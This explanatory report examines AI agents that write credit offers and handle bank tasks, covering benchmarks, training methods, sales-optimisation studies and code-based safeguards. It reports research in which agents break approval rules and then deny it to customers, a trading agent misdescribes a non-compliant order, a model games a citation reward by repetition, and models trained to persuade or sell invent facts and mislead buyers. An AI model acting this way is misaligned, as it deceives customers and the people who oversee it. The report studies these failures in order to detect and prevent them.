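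Some of the errors resemble bad sales advice. In one task, the customer wanted the highest possible savings rate. Many agents recommended an account with an advertised bonus for customers who also took a credit card, although another account paid more without the bonus. In another task, a customer falsely said that the bank had approved all of his disputed charges, and many agents credited the money without checking.

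Scores have since doubled. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, runs the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a leaderboard for the same tasks. In December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. The leaderboard does not include results for repeated attempts.

Agents do better on more routine work. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) reports that 16 systems succeeded on 64.3% to 83.6% of 555 business tasks. To succeed, an agent had to pass every check on its actions, its replies and the resulting records. Even the best system failed at least one check on about one task in six.

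### Success once and success every time

A chatbot that gets a disclosure right in one demonstration may not do so for the next customer. If each conversation succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n conversations all succeed is:

pⁿ

A chatbot with a 95% success rate has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of getting five conversations in a row right. The chance falls to 60% for ten conversations and 36% for twenty. Over 1,000 conversations, the chatbot would make about 50 mistakes. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which sets agents the goal of twenty successes in a row. An agent that is right 95% of the time would usually miss that goal.

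*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) reports the most recent repeated tests in banking. Four current models each attempted 50 tasks eight times. Half the tasks were written assignments and half were conversations with a simulated bank employee. The tasks, such as reconciling payments and releasing collateral, are closer to back-office work than to selling.

| Model | Assignments: one attempt | Assignments: all eight | Conversations: one attempt | Conversations: all eight |
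|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 32% | 42.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 24% | 44.0% | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 0% | 36.5% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 4% | 36.5% | 0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol have almost the same success rate on single attempts at the conversations, but Sol succeeded all eight times on five of the 25 tasks and Opus on only two. With so few tasks, that gap could be partly luck. The simple formula assumes the same chance of success on every task, which doesn't fit Sol's results in the table. With a 42.5% chance on each task, Sol would succeed all eight times on about 0.1% of them, but it did so on 20% and failed every time on 11 of the 25.

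Failures that cluster like this are easier for a lender to find and correct than random ones. Suppose two chatbots each give lawful answers in 95% of conversations. One omits the APR at random, while the other is wrong only about one store card, which comes up in 5% of conversations. The lender can find the second fault by asking a few test questions about each product. A single success rate does not distinguish between the two chatbots, so testers should also publish results for each task.

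Rupawalla's most instructive task for lending involved two returned payments with processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, the models deducted the fees from the amounts they credited to the customer, then charged the same fees again. All four models made this error, and in most of those attempts it left the customer $344.20 short. An APR calculation also depends on whether a fee has already come out of the amount the borrower receives, and a current model may get this wrong even when it has the records.

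Models that completed more work did not necessarily break fewer rules. On nine tasks that required approval for a payment, Grok 4.7 never paid without approval or paid the wrong amount, although it tied for the lowest completion rate in conversations. The other three models broke the approval rule in 18% to 27% of the attempts in which they made a payment. Rupawalla concluded that banks should not yet use such agents without supervision.

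### What the agent did and what it told the customer

Many of these tests grade an agent by the records it leaves behind. In τ-Banking, for example, success depends on the final state of the company's database, so an agent that quoted the wrong APR but opened the right account could pass.

Grading only the conversation, by contrast, can miss forbidden actions. In 26% of the conversations in which Huyut's models broke a rule, they told the customer that they had not taken the forbidden action. Typically, a model cancelled a credit agreement after the deadline and then, when the customer asked for an exception, replied that it could not cancel. A compliance officer who read only the transcript would have recorded each of these cases as a correct refusal. The true rate is uncertain because the customer's scripted question presupposed a refusal and may have encouraged the denial.

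A model that grades transcripts can make the same mistake. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares several ways of scoring 2,160 simulated airline and retail conversations. In 11 of them, the agent made a forbidden change to the records. A language model judge passed 10 or all 11 of these, depending on what information it received, and a stronger judge passed six. A simple program that compared the expected changes with the actual ones caught all 11. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mismatch in simulated trading, where an agent's order broke a price limit but the agent described the order as compliant in its explanation.

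In a credit offer, the law regulates the message itself, so a tester cannot rely on the records alone. If a chatbot replies "about $334 a month", the records may be accurate, but the tester has to read the message to see that the APR is missing.

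## Training experiments: teaching rules to models, and what training for sales does

Most of the systems in the tests above received their rules in the prompt. A lender can instead train a model on the rules, so that it reliably adds the disclosures that a statement such as "$334 a month" triggers. The lender may also train a model to sell, which can make it less likely to follow the rules. None of the experiments described here trained a model to write credit offers. The evidence on teaching rules comes mostly from invented company policies, privacy law and Chinese court cases, and the evidence on selling comes from electronics, house viewings and historical criminal trials.

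### Four ways to train a rule into a model

A loan advertisement that states a payment must also state the repayment terms and the APR. The simplest way to teach a model this rule is to fine-tune it on compliant copy. Developers collect marketing requests and pair each with an advertisement that lawyers have approved. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make each next word of the approved text more probable. After enough examples, the model tends to follow "$333.97 a month" with "for 48 months" and "16.7% APR". If every example contains disclosures, the model will probably also add them to "monthly payments to suit your needs", which doesn't require them. The examples should therefore include offers without triggering terms, and requests that leave out the fee, where the right response is to ask for it.

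Preference training uses pairs, such as a lawful and an unlawful version of the same advertisement. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), enlarges this margin:

margin = ln(new ÷ old probability of the lawful version) − ln(new ÷ old probability of the unlawful version)

A pair can isolate one requirement, for example by contrasting the lawful "no interest if paid in full within 6 months" with the unlawful "six months interest-free". But the margin can also grow when both versions become less probable. If the lawful version's probability halves and the unlawful version's falls to a tenth, the margin rises from 0 to 1.6. The model then more often writes other versions, which lawyers may never have seen.

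In reinforcement learning, a checker scores the model's drafts. GRPO, the method Capital One used to train its checkers, compares each draft with the others written for the same request:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose three of eight drafts contain every disclosure and score 1, while the other five score 0. The lawful drafts each get an advantage of about 1.29, and the others get about −0.77. Training raises or lowers each draft's probability accordingly. Nobody has to write example advertisements, but, as in Capital One's training, the model learns nothing when all eight drafts are equally bad.

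The last method, deliberative alignment, trains a model to recall a written policy and reason over it before answering. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes it as embedding the ability to identify the relevant policy. Developers typically generate reasoning from a model that is shown the policy, then train on that reasoning with the policy text removed. If asked for a headline with a monthly payment, the trained model would first work out that stating a payment on a closed-end loan requires the ad to disclose further terms, and then write the copy.

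| Training | The rule changes | The model lacks a fact | The terms are a rare combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant examples | The old copy keeps teaching the old rule | It may invent a plausible figure, unless examples show it asking | It tends to fall back on the commonest pattern |
| Preference pairs | The "lawful" half of a pair may now be the unlawful one | Pairs can teach the wording of an APR, but not its value | Someone has to write a pair for it |
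| Reinforcement learning | Developers must update the checker and train again | A checker without the lender's records rewards a false APR as readily as a true one | Some drafts must get it right before the model can learn |
| Recall of a policy | It may recall the old text | Reasoning can reveal that a fee is missing, but cannot supply it | Best prospects, if it recalls the rule correctly |

### When the policy changes after training

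Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the best test of a changed rule in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*. They trained two 32-billion-parameter models to follow invented company policies without the policy text in the prompt. Their main reason was cost, since policy documents in commercial prompts can already run to about 50,000 tokens, or tens of thousands of words.

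A program generated the policies, with conditions nested one, two or three deep. Credit rules nest in a similar way. For example, whether a lender may advertise "no closing costs" depends on the product and, for a home equity line, on whether the borrower might owe a recording fee.

Fine-tuning on worked examples taught the deeper conditions slowly. With one level of conditions, the older model, Qwen2.5-32B, completed 80% of tasks after 5,000 examples and 98% after 30,000. With three levels, it completed 14% and 52%. The researchers then added an earlier training stage, for which a language model sorted the policy into facts, required behaviour and conditions, and wrote practice material for each, including simulated cases for the hardest conditions. This raised the three-level result to 85%. A lender would probably do better to generate practice cases for its most awkward rules before collecting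 more ordinary advertisements.

The newer model, Qwen3-32B, could already follow many of the policies from the prompt. The table shows its results at three levels of conditions. For the changed policies, the prompt contained the new rules.

| Method | Original policy | Policy partly overridden | Policy replaced | Questions about the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt, no training | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
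| Fine-tuning on 30,000 examples | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same, after the added stage | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

After fine-tuning, the model could not use a new rule even when it was given the rule. Liu and colleagues suggest that this training hard-codes solutions to tasks and does little to teach the policy itself. The last column supports this, since the model answered questions about the policy best right after the added stage, and its score fell as it was given more worked examples.

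The experiment was limited because the policies were artificial, each result came from a single run, and the training included no practice at switching rules, which Liu and colleagues expect would help. *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (2025) is more encouraging and shows that training does not have to make a model ignore its instructions. Its three-stage training handled updated rules better than the other training methods it tested, and the trained model also did better than an untrained one when both had the policy in the prompt.

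This matters because credit rules change often. The American dollar limit changes every January, and Britain dropped several restrictions on wording in November 2026. A British model trained on older copy might keep rejecting "£13.83 a week" even if its new instructions clearly permitted it. Dou and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their checker, FinGuard, whose training reflects Chinese regulation as it stood when they collected the documents. A lender would do better to keep changeable figures and wording in the prompt, where staff can edit them the same day.

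The case for training is even weaker if the model already follows the rules from the prompt. Huyut's bank models followed the APR rule every time when given the whole manual. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, training helped the weaker model a great deal, but on the generated policies the stronger model did no better than it had with the policy in its prompt. On τ-bench tasks the stronger model improved slightly, completing 28.7% after training compared with 27.0% with the policy in its prompt. The main gain was a prompt up to 97.3% shorter, which saves little when the rules for one loan product fill only a few pages.

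### Training on law, and what preference pairs did

Other researchers have trained models on real legislation. *Context Reasoner* (2025) first trained a model on filtered examples of legal reasoning about privacy and AI law, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct conclusions about compliance. *Safety Compliance* (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on about half of 1,012 cases built from the EU's data protection regulation. The model judged 75.7% of the remaining cases correctly, and its accuracy ranged from 54% to 100% across chapters of the law. A lender could not rely on a model that gets one case in four wrong, though this model was small. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) raised a model's score on written specifications from 51.0% to 62.9% without further training, by having it reason through them in stages before it answered.

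*FinRegGuard* compares training methods on US financial regulation. It contains 100,000 generated samples based on 75 regulatory documents. Each has a request meant to evade a rule, an analysis of it, the steps of the evasion and a compliant response. The researchers tested whether five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters could detect evasion, and scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for guessing.

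Prompting alone reached at most 0.443. Fine-tuning raised one model, Gemma3-4B, from 0.126 to 0.581. Across models, fine-tuning averaged 0.434 and preference training only 0.112. If a test has equal numbers of evasive and compliant requests, and a checker makes errors equally often on both, then:

accuracy = (1 + MCC) ÷ 2

On that assumption, the two averages mean that about 72% and 56% of verdicts were correct. The gap may arise because a preference pair teaches a model which of two responses to write, while the test asked it for a verdict. Preference training might therefore work better for writing copy than it did here for judging requests. Even so, if a lender uses one model for both jobs, training that improves the model's copy could make it a much worse checker.

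Models that had to reason in a set structure also did worse than those given ordinary fine-tuning, although they produced citations a reader could follow. But in Capital One's experiments, models did better with written reasoning. The models in both studies were very small by current standards, and the benefit of reasoning seems to depend heavily on a model's size and on how developers reward it.

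*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used training examples for Chinese court cases that had about four times as much reasoning as answer, so ordinary fine-tuning gave most of the weight to the reasoning. When the researchers weighted the two parts equally, the average score rose from 0.740 to 0.767. The same imbalance would arise in a credit offer, where a page of legal analysis might lead to one line of copy and the most important figure, "16.7%", is only a few characters long.

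### Earning the reward without following the rule

Hu and colleagues also show how training against a rule checker can go wrong. They rewarded a model for the share of its legal citations that referred to real provisions. That share rose from 0.542 to 0.934, but the score for applying the right law barely changed, from 0.667 to 0.669. The model had learned to repeat itself, giving 12.5 citations per answer instead of 3.2 and mentioning each correct and relevant provision nearly five times.

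A model scored on the share of its citations that are real can raise its score by repeating a real citation, without removing an invented one. An answer with one real citation and one invented one scores 50%. If the model cites the real provision eight more times, the answer scores 90% and still contains the invented citation. Similarly, a lender that rewarded the share of rates labelled "APR" could get an advertisement that repeats the APR five times and still includes an unlabelled add-on rate.

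The most effective remedy in this experiment was a program that regularly tested the model on the real task, dropped the citation reward once progress stalled, and restored the best earlier version of the model. Citations then averaged 4.3 per answer, and the score for applying the law rose to 0.681. A lender could do the same if it had a separate set of offers that lawyers had marked and that was kept out of training.

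*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a stricter way to judge answers in training, using law translated into a formal language that a program can verify. It calls this "a perfect reward signal". The method would suit triggering terms, since the rules for them are largely a list of conditions. But the reward would not be perfect for credit, because a false figure can be consistent with the rest of an advertisement. "15% APR" on the loan with the withheld fee is consistent with every other figure in its advertisement, so training that rewarded a formal proof of consistency would reward a false statement.

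### Training a model to win customers

A lender that trains for compliance usually wants sales as well. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when sales are the only goal. They had two models with about 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, write pitches for 1,024 electronics products from Amazon. The prompt told the models to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description". For each product, a model wrote two pitches. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 customers with invented biographies, each of whom explained their thoughts and picked one pitch.

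The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They tested both versions on 1,024 other products. GPT-4o judged whether each pitch involved unfair or deceptive conduct, a question based on the US ban on deception that also applies to lenders.

| Model and training | Customers who chose the trained model's pitch | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
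|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

In the study's headline result, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training. The version of Llama with the 6.3-point sales gain had a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing, and the one with the 14.0% rise gained 5.9 points in sales. Both rises in deception are relative to a low starting rate. The 14.0% rise was from 23 deceptive pitches in 1,024 to about 27. GPT-4o judged every pitch three times, and in two of those rounds the version with the 14.0% rise had the same rate before and after training.

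Qwen's misrepresentation rose more clearly, but its sales barely increased, which hardly fits the idea of a trade-off between truth and sales. The consistency of the increases in misrepresentation is better evidence. El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described by age, sex, education, income and where they lived, and misrepresentation again rose in all four comparisons. For Llama trained on comments, it rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, with an increase in every round of judging. Increases in all eight comparisons are unlikely to be pure chance, even though some of the comparisons share a starting model.

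To validate the probe, the researchers labelled 20 pitches by hand. The probe caught eight of the ten misrepresentations and flagged none of the ten honest pitches. This is some evidence against gross errors, but ten honest pitches are far too few to confirm rates of 1% or 2%. A probe that wrongly flagged a quarter of honest pitches would have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the ten. The change after training is more trustworthy than the rates, because a fault in the probe would affect the rates both before and after training.

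In one example of how the errors arise, a model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the case's material before training. After training on preferred pitches, the model claimed "high-quality materials", and after training on comments as well, it claimed "soft and flexible silicone material". The product description never mentioned silicone. Without anyone asking it to lie, a model tuned the same way on loans could go from not mentioning fees to claiming "low fees" and then "no processing fee".

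### Rewarding persuasion alone

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026) reports a stronger effect. The study used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Given a fixed list of evidence, a model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a simulated juror to convict. The fixed list makes invented claims easy to spot, much as a lender's table of product terms would.

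The reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of guilt, plus a little for correct formatting. The prompt told the prosecutor to be honest. The models trained for 100 steps of reinforcement learning against a sceptical juror who started at 10%. Afterwards, both raised that probability by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 49 for the model with 4 billion parameters and 37 for the one with 8 billion. The number of distinct misaligned tactics per trial, such as misstating evidence or dictating the verdict, rose by more than 25%. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, and included surveillance video from a pub in a theft case from an era without cameras.

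The habit carried over when the researchers had the trained models persuade a buyer to view a house. The models invented more facts than they had before training, and the larger model, which had received no training on houses, more than doubled its fabrications.

Honest tactics such as logical argument also tended to sway the juror, so the models could earn the reward without dishonesty. But the reward did not depend on whether a tactic was honest, and training reinforced whatever worked. The models also became worse at recognising what they had made up. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication was error and some was deception. The difference matters little to a borrower or under the US ban on deception.

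They then tried several remedies.

| Remedy | Change in misaligned tactics (4B / 8B model) | Change in persuasion (4B / 8B model) |
|---|---|---|
| List of allowed and forbidden tactics in the prompt, before reinforcement learning | −6.2% / −13.8% | Not yet trained |
| The list, plus fine-tuning on clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini, before reinforcement learning | −45.1% / −16.4% | Not yet trained |
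| The list, plus a penalty for misaligned tactics during training | −56.7% / −55.3% | +27.3% / +26.0% |
| The list, clean examples and the penalty | −72.1% / −60.5% | +31.0% / +48.5% |

The effects of instructions and clean examples did not last. Once the researchers rewarded persuasion alone, the models soon returned to forbidden tactics, sometimes after correctly identifying them as forbidden in their reasoning. Training a model to detect fabrications made its detection nearly perfect but left the number of misaligned tactics almost unchanged. So a lender can't assume that a model that passes a test on Regulation Z will follow the regulation under pressure to sell.

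The penalty reduced misaligned tactics but also made the model less persuasive, and it reduced coercion more than false or distorted claims. Credit offers need the opposite, because false terms are the more serious problem there. The design of the penalty may be partly responsible. The model lost 0.3 points for each type of misaligned tactic it used, regardless of how many times it used it, so inventing six facts was penalized no more than inventing one. A lender should penalize every violation.

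The same language model played the juror, judged the tactics and supplied the penalties, so the prosecutor could have learned to use tactics that this model failed to detect. The researchers compared the model's verdicts on 30 trials with those of human reviewers and found 95% agreement (kappa 0.81). The remedies also ranked similarly when a model from another developer played the juror.

### Selling a house without misleading the buyer

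*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the house-viewing task. A seller knows whether a house has five features, such as a garage, and tries to persuade a buyer to visit. The researchers measured how far the conversation moved the buyer's beliefs from the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across four tasks, this measure matched human ratings of deception better than counting false statements did (a correlation of 0.79, against 0.61).

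The models misled buyers without being told to. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.20 in its raw form and 0.67 after its developer trained it to follow instructions. The raw version may have been more honest only because it was worse at pursuing a sale. Abdulhai and colleagues then trained the 8-billion-parameter version in several ways.

| Seller | Success at the task | How far it misled the buyer |
|---|---|---|
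| Llama 8B, standard instruction-trained version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 70B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 27B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning to reduce deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Reinforcement learning cut deception by 77.6% compared with the standard version. Task success fell by about a quarter, which the researchers describe as insignificant but a sales manager would notice. Filtering the training conversations halved deception with almost no loss of task success, so it looks like the better place for a lender to start. The results varied a good deal between conversations, so small differences in the table mean little.

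This measure records how much the buyer's beliefs move away from the truth. If a buyer wrongly assumes that the house has a garage and the seller says nothing, the belief doesn't change and the seller's score doesn't worsen. A chatbot that never mentioned the APR could also do well on this measure, so a lender would have to penalise missing disclosures separately.

### Do simulated buyers prove anything about real ones?

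All three studies can be criticised for using language models as the customers. A model may prefer text in its own style, and real people can check a claim, remember being cheated and complain. In the Old Bailey experiment, the juror's instructions also stated that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, which made inventing evidence unusually effective.

El and Zou tested part of the objection. They showed 38 people pairs of descriptions for 49 products, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained on pitches and comments. People chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% rate among simulated customers. The stated odds against chance are somewhat too high because they were calculated as if every choice were independent, when each person made about two dozen. The agreement is still good evidence that what persuades simulated customers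 also persuades people.

The test did not establish whether people would have punished a false claim, since nobody bought anything or received a product. El and Zou accept that feedback from real users might reduce misrepresentation. That is plausible for a watch case, which a buyer can hold and return, but less so for a loan. A borrower who reads a false claim of "no processing fee", like the one in Go Direct's mailer, can't check it until the contract arrives, and many won't notice even then that it was false.

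Another fair objection is that most of the models were small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models might find more honest ways to persuade, or better ways to mislead. Wei and colleagues point to a business simulation in which Claude Opus 5, a frontier model from July 2026, used misaligned tactics to get better prices from suppliers, so size alone evidently doesn't prevent such behavior.

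### Tuning on clicks

A lender doesn't need a laboratory to apply this pressure. Suppose it has a model write two versions of each offer, sends both, keeps the one that brings more applications and fine-tunes the model on the winners. This is El and Zou's method with real customers. If a share f of drafts contains a false or misleading claim, and such drafts beat honest ones with probability w, their share among the winners is:

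f² + 2f(1 − f)w

If 2% of drafts are misleading and they win 65% of the time, 2.6% of the winners are misleading, a change few compliance teams would notice. But if the retrained model reproduces that share and the lender repeats the process every month, the share reaches about 23% after ten rounds. The assumptions are simple and the 65% is invented, but even a small, steady advantage for misleading copy would make the share grow.

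The advantage could come from omitting credit terms. "$334 a month" is shorter and more attractive than the same offer with a 48-month term, a 16.7% APR and a $360 fee, so a test based on clicks may well favour the version without them. Commercial safeguards won't necessarily block training for sales. When El and Zou tried to tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected their election data as unsafe but accepted their sales data.

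If a lender scores ads by clicks or applications, it is counting actions that happen before most borrowers learn the full terms. It could instead reward ads for loans that customers keep after reading the contract, or subtract points for complaints, though those results arrive weeks later and in smaller numbers. It could also compare only ads that have already passed a legal check. That would remove the obvious violations, but the winner might still be the lawful ad whose APR borrowers are least likely to notice.

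## Systems that combine fixed code, generated text and human approval

When a lender relies on prompting or training, the model still writes the whole offer, including the figures. A lender can instead take every figure from its records and a calculator, and have the model write only the prose around them. A program then detects triggering terms and adds lawyer-approved disclosures, a checker reviews the result, and a person approves it if there is time.

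### The $12,000 loan, step by step

The process starts with the lender's record of the loan, which is for $12,000 at 15% over 48 months, with a 3% fee that the lender deducts from the amount it pays out. From that record, fixed code calculates a monthly payment of $333.97 and an APR of 16.7%. This step catches the most common false figure, the 15% contract rate presented as an APR. If the fee field is empty, the code should stop, because an empty field can mean either that there is no fee or that nobody entered it.

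The model then receives a request for a headline that leads with the monthly payment, but it doesn't receive the amount. It writes words around a labelled gap, such as "A new kitchen for PAYMENT a month", and code fills in the figure. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, describes a version in which the code also rejects any wording from the model that contains a digit. The model therefore can't round $333.97 down to $330 or add "rates from 9%". The digit test would miss "nine percent", so a lender would have to ban number words too.

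Gaps also make triggering terms easier to detect. If a payment can enter the text only through the gap labelled PAYMENT, the program can detect it without interpreting the sentence. The program then adds the required disclosure, using the approved text: "Example: Borrow $12,000 and pay $333.97 a month for 48 months. 16.7% APR. We deduct a $360 fee, so you receive $11,640."

The checker is the first step that compares the model's prose with the disclosure. Suppose the model's second sentence was "Keep every dollar you borrow." It contains no figure and no triggering term, but it contradicts the $360 deduction. Handschuh and colleagues describe a useful checker called the read-back check. A second model receives only the finished text and lists the facts in it, and code then compares that list with the record. If the lender uses several checkers, the cautious policy is to follow the strictest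 result and treat a missing result as a warning, but this produces more false alarms. Two checkers that each independently flag 10% of lawful offers will together flag 19%.

Finally, a person reviews the offer as the borrower will see it and can catch pale grey type or a layout that imitates a government letter. There is no time for this review in a live chat. If an earlier step rejects a reply, the code can send the approved example without the generated text.

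### What gets past these steps

Generated text can imply a loan term without stating it. "Borrow when she starts high school and make your last payment when she graduates" contains no number and no gap, but an American reader can easily work out that the loan lasts four years. The phrase is therefore probably a triggering term, but the program would add nothing. A checker might notice, though the best small model that Purpura and colleagues trained missed about a quarter of planted violations. The simplest remedy is to add the full example to every written loan offer, whether or not the program finds a trigger. This makes the offers longer, but the lender no longer depends on anyone spotting the implication.

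A disclosure can also be present but off the screen. A phone notification might show "A new kitchen for $333.97 a month" and hide the rest until the customer taps it. In a chat, the disclosure can scroll out of view before the borrower decides. Because the text is complete, it passes every text check. To catch the problem, the code would have to examine an image of the message at common screen sizes. Putting the disclosure above the sales copy would prevent much of the problem.

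The hardest case is a true sentence that misleads, such as "You won't pay us a cent until your first monthly payment." This is true because the lender takes its $360 fee out of the loan, but many readers would conclude that there is no upfront fee. A read-back check would miss the problem, because it would list "nothing to pay before the first payment", which agrees with the record. The example below the headline does mention the fee, but, as in the FTC's car dealer cases, a disclosure doesn't always correct a headline. Catching the sentence requires predicting what a reader will infer from it, which a person or a capable language model might be able to do but a comparison of facts can't.

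The design also concentrates risk in the lender's records. If someone wrongly enters the fee as 2%, the calculator produces an APR of 16.1%, the disclosure repeats it, and the checker confirms that the two figures match. The lender would find the error only by comparing its offers with the accounts it opens.

### Do the gaps work?

The clearest figures come from a hackathon in October 2026, whose results Handschuh and colleagues collected from the entrants' files without rerunning the tests. One team built a system that generates civil protection alerts. When a small model filled gaps in sentences that code had built, the official hazard term and all the facts appeared word for word in 99% of 120 alerts, compared with 45% when the same model translated the alerts freely. A larger model from the same family scored 98% when filling gaps and 71% when translating freely. The models in this test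 could see the facts, so the design was weaker than one that withholds them. In another entry, a second reader cut the number of instructions with a changed meaning from about 96 to about 4 out of 2,078.

Handschuh and colleagues also report a simple task with five documents on which the combined system was no more accurate than a model alone. The model alone was right in all 12 runs and cost 0.28 cents a case, against 0.72 cents for the combined system.

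*Better Deck or Different Judge?* (Gibert, Despujols and Rochet, 2026) studies a system that writes presentations for corporate bankers. Code builds a registry of facts, each with its value, unit and period, and templates take their figures from it. A check rejects any number that didn't come from the registry. If the registry gives a company's debt as 2.99 times its earnings, the check should reject "about 3.0 times". Another check should reject a title that claims the ratio fell when it rose.

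Seven AI judges scored 17 of these presentations between 8.5 and 16.9 points higher, out of 100, than presentations the same mid-sized model wrote from a short prompt. But Claude Opus, a more capable model, did about as well as the combined system from a short prompt alone. The judges scored the combined system between 2.1 points lower and 4.3 points higher than Opus. No people scored the presentations, and the developers had tuned the system on the same 17 assignments. These results give a lender little reason to expect better writing from fixed code than from a more capable model. Fixed code is useful because it gives the lender control over the figures, which a score for overall quality hardly measures.

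### Turning a rule into code

A language model can help write the program that detects triggering terms. *Compliance-to-Code* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Beijing Stock Exchange's rules for listed companies. The rules comprise 361 articles, according to the paper's breakdown by subject, though its abstract calls them regulations. Experts broke them into 1,159 requirements and marked who each one binds, under what condition, and what it requires them to do. The researchers made 307 Python programming tasks from the requirements that a computer could decide. In most tasks, the model had to supply one or two missing lines, and in 58 it had to write a whole program. The table shows how often a small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote code that passed every test on its first attempt, after seeing one worked example.

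| What the model received | All 307 tasks | The 58 whole programs |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the rule | 52.9% | 0.7% |
| The experts' breakdown of the rule | 60.6% | 35.1% |
| The breakdown and written reasoning steps | 78.1% | 59.4% |

Current models would very likely do better, but the gain from having experts break up the rule is still informative. When Li and colleagues ran their whole process automatically, they traced about 45% of the failures to the earlier step of breaking up the rule and only about 10% to ordinary programming errors.

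One of the paper's examples resembles the APR problem. A company may not announce a large issue of bonus shares if its earnings per share after the issue would be below 0.2 yuan. If a company earns 0.25 yuan a share and issues five new shares for every ten existing ones, its earnings per share would fall to about 0.17 yuan, so the rule forbids the announcement. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, wrote code that did not adjust earnings per share for the new shares. A programmer who calculated an APR from the $12,000 the borrower owes, instead of the $11,640 the borrower receives, would make a similar mistake.

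A 78% success rate would be far too low for messages to borrowers, but code is different because the lender writes it once. Lawyers can read it, programmers can test it on every example in the official commentary, and once correct it stays correct until the rule changes. It is harder to tell how much of the law can be turned into code. Li and colleagues left out highly ambiguous rules. *Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements* (2026) reports that 77.6% of the requirements in 19 financial regulatory documents were suitable for automatic testing. That share could be quite different for credit advertising, where the relevant facts are often outside the text.

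### Word rules with a model judge behind them

In the Amazon advertising system, fixed code rejected copy containing forbidden words, such as "clearance", and a model judge scored the rest. Human reviewers rejected 2.79% of the 150,000 advertisements, or about 4,185. The automatic system caught only 45% of those and passed the other 2,295 or so, although it agreed with the reviewers on nearly 90% of all advertisements. Some of the 2,295 were probably acceptable, since the reviewers also made mistakes.

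Liu and colleagues could make the judge stricter. At the strictest setting they report, the system caught about 65% of the advertisements people had rejected, but it also rejected about 52,900 that people had accepted, compared with 13,350 before. A retailer can generate replacements. A lender could do the same with bulk email, but in a live chat each wrongly rejected message means a delay or a stock reply.

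Better data helped more than any change to the judge. In an early trial on 3,000 keywords, reviewers rejected 15% of the advertisements, partly because the system confused ice hockey's Stanley Cup with a popular brand of drinking cup. The team then took its product details from the retailer's own search results, and the rejection rate was 2.79% in a later test on 10,000 keywords. The keywords differed, so the data may not explain the whole improvement. The result is still a good reason for a lender to spend money on accurate product records before improving the judge.

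### How well people review text in volume

Reviewing 150,000 messages at one minute each would take 2,500 hours. Faulty drafts add to the work. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of this problem based on 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Reviewers under this pressure may also change how they read.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of computer code written by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the code in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth. Their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and those whose approvals rose most tended to cut their comments most. In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so the reviewers may have become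 careless, or the AI agents may have improved enough to justify more approvals. A lender whose reviewers approve a growing share of AI-generated advertising should find out why.

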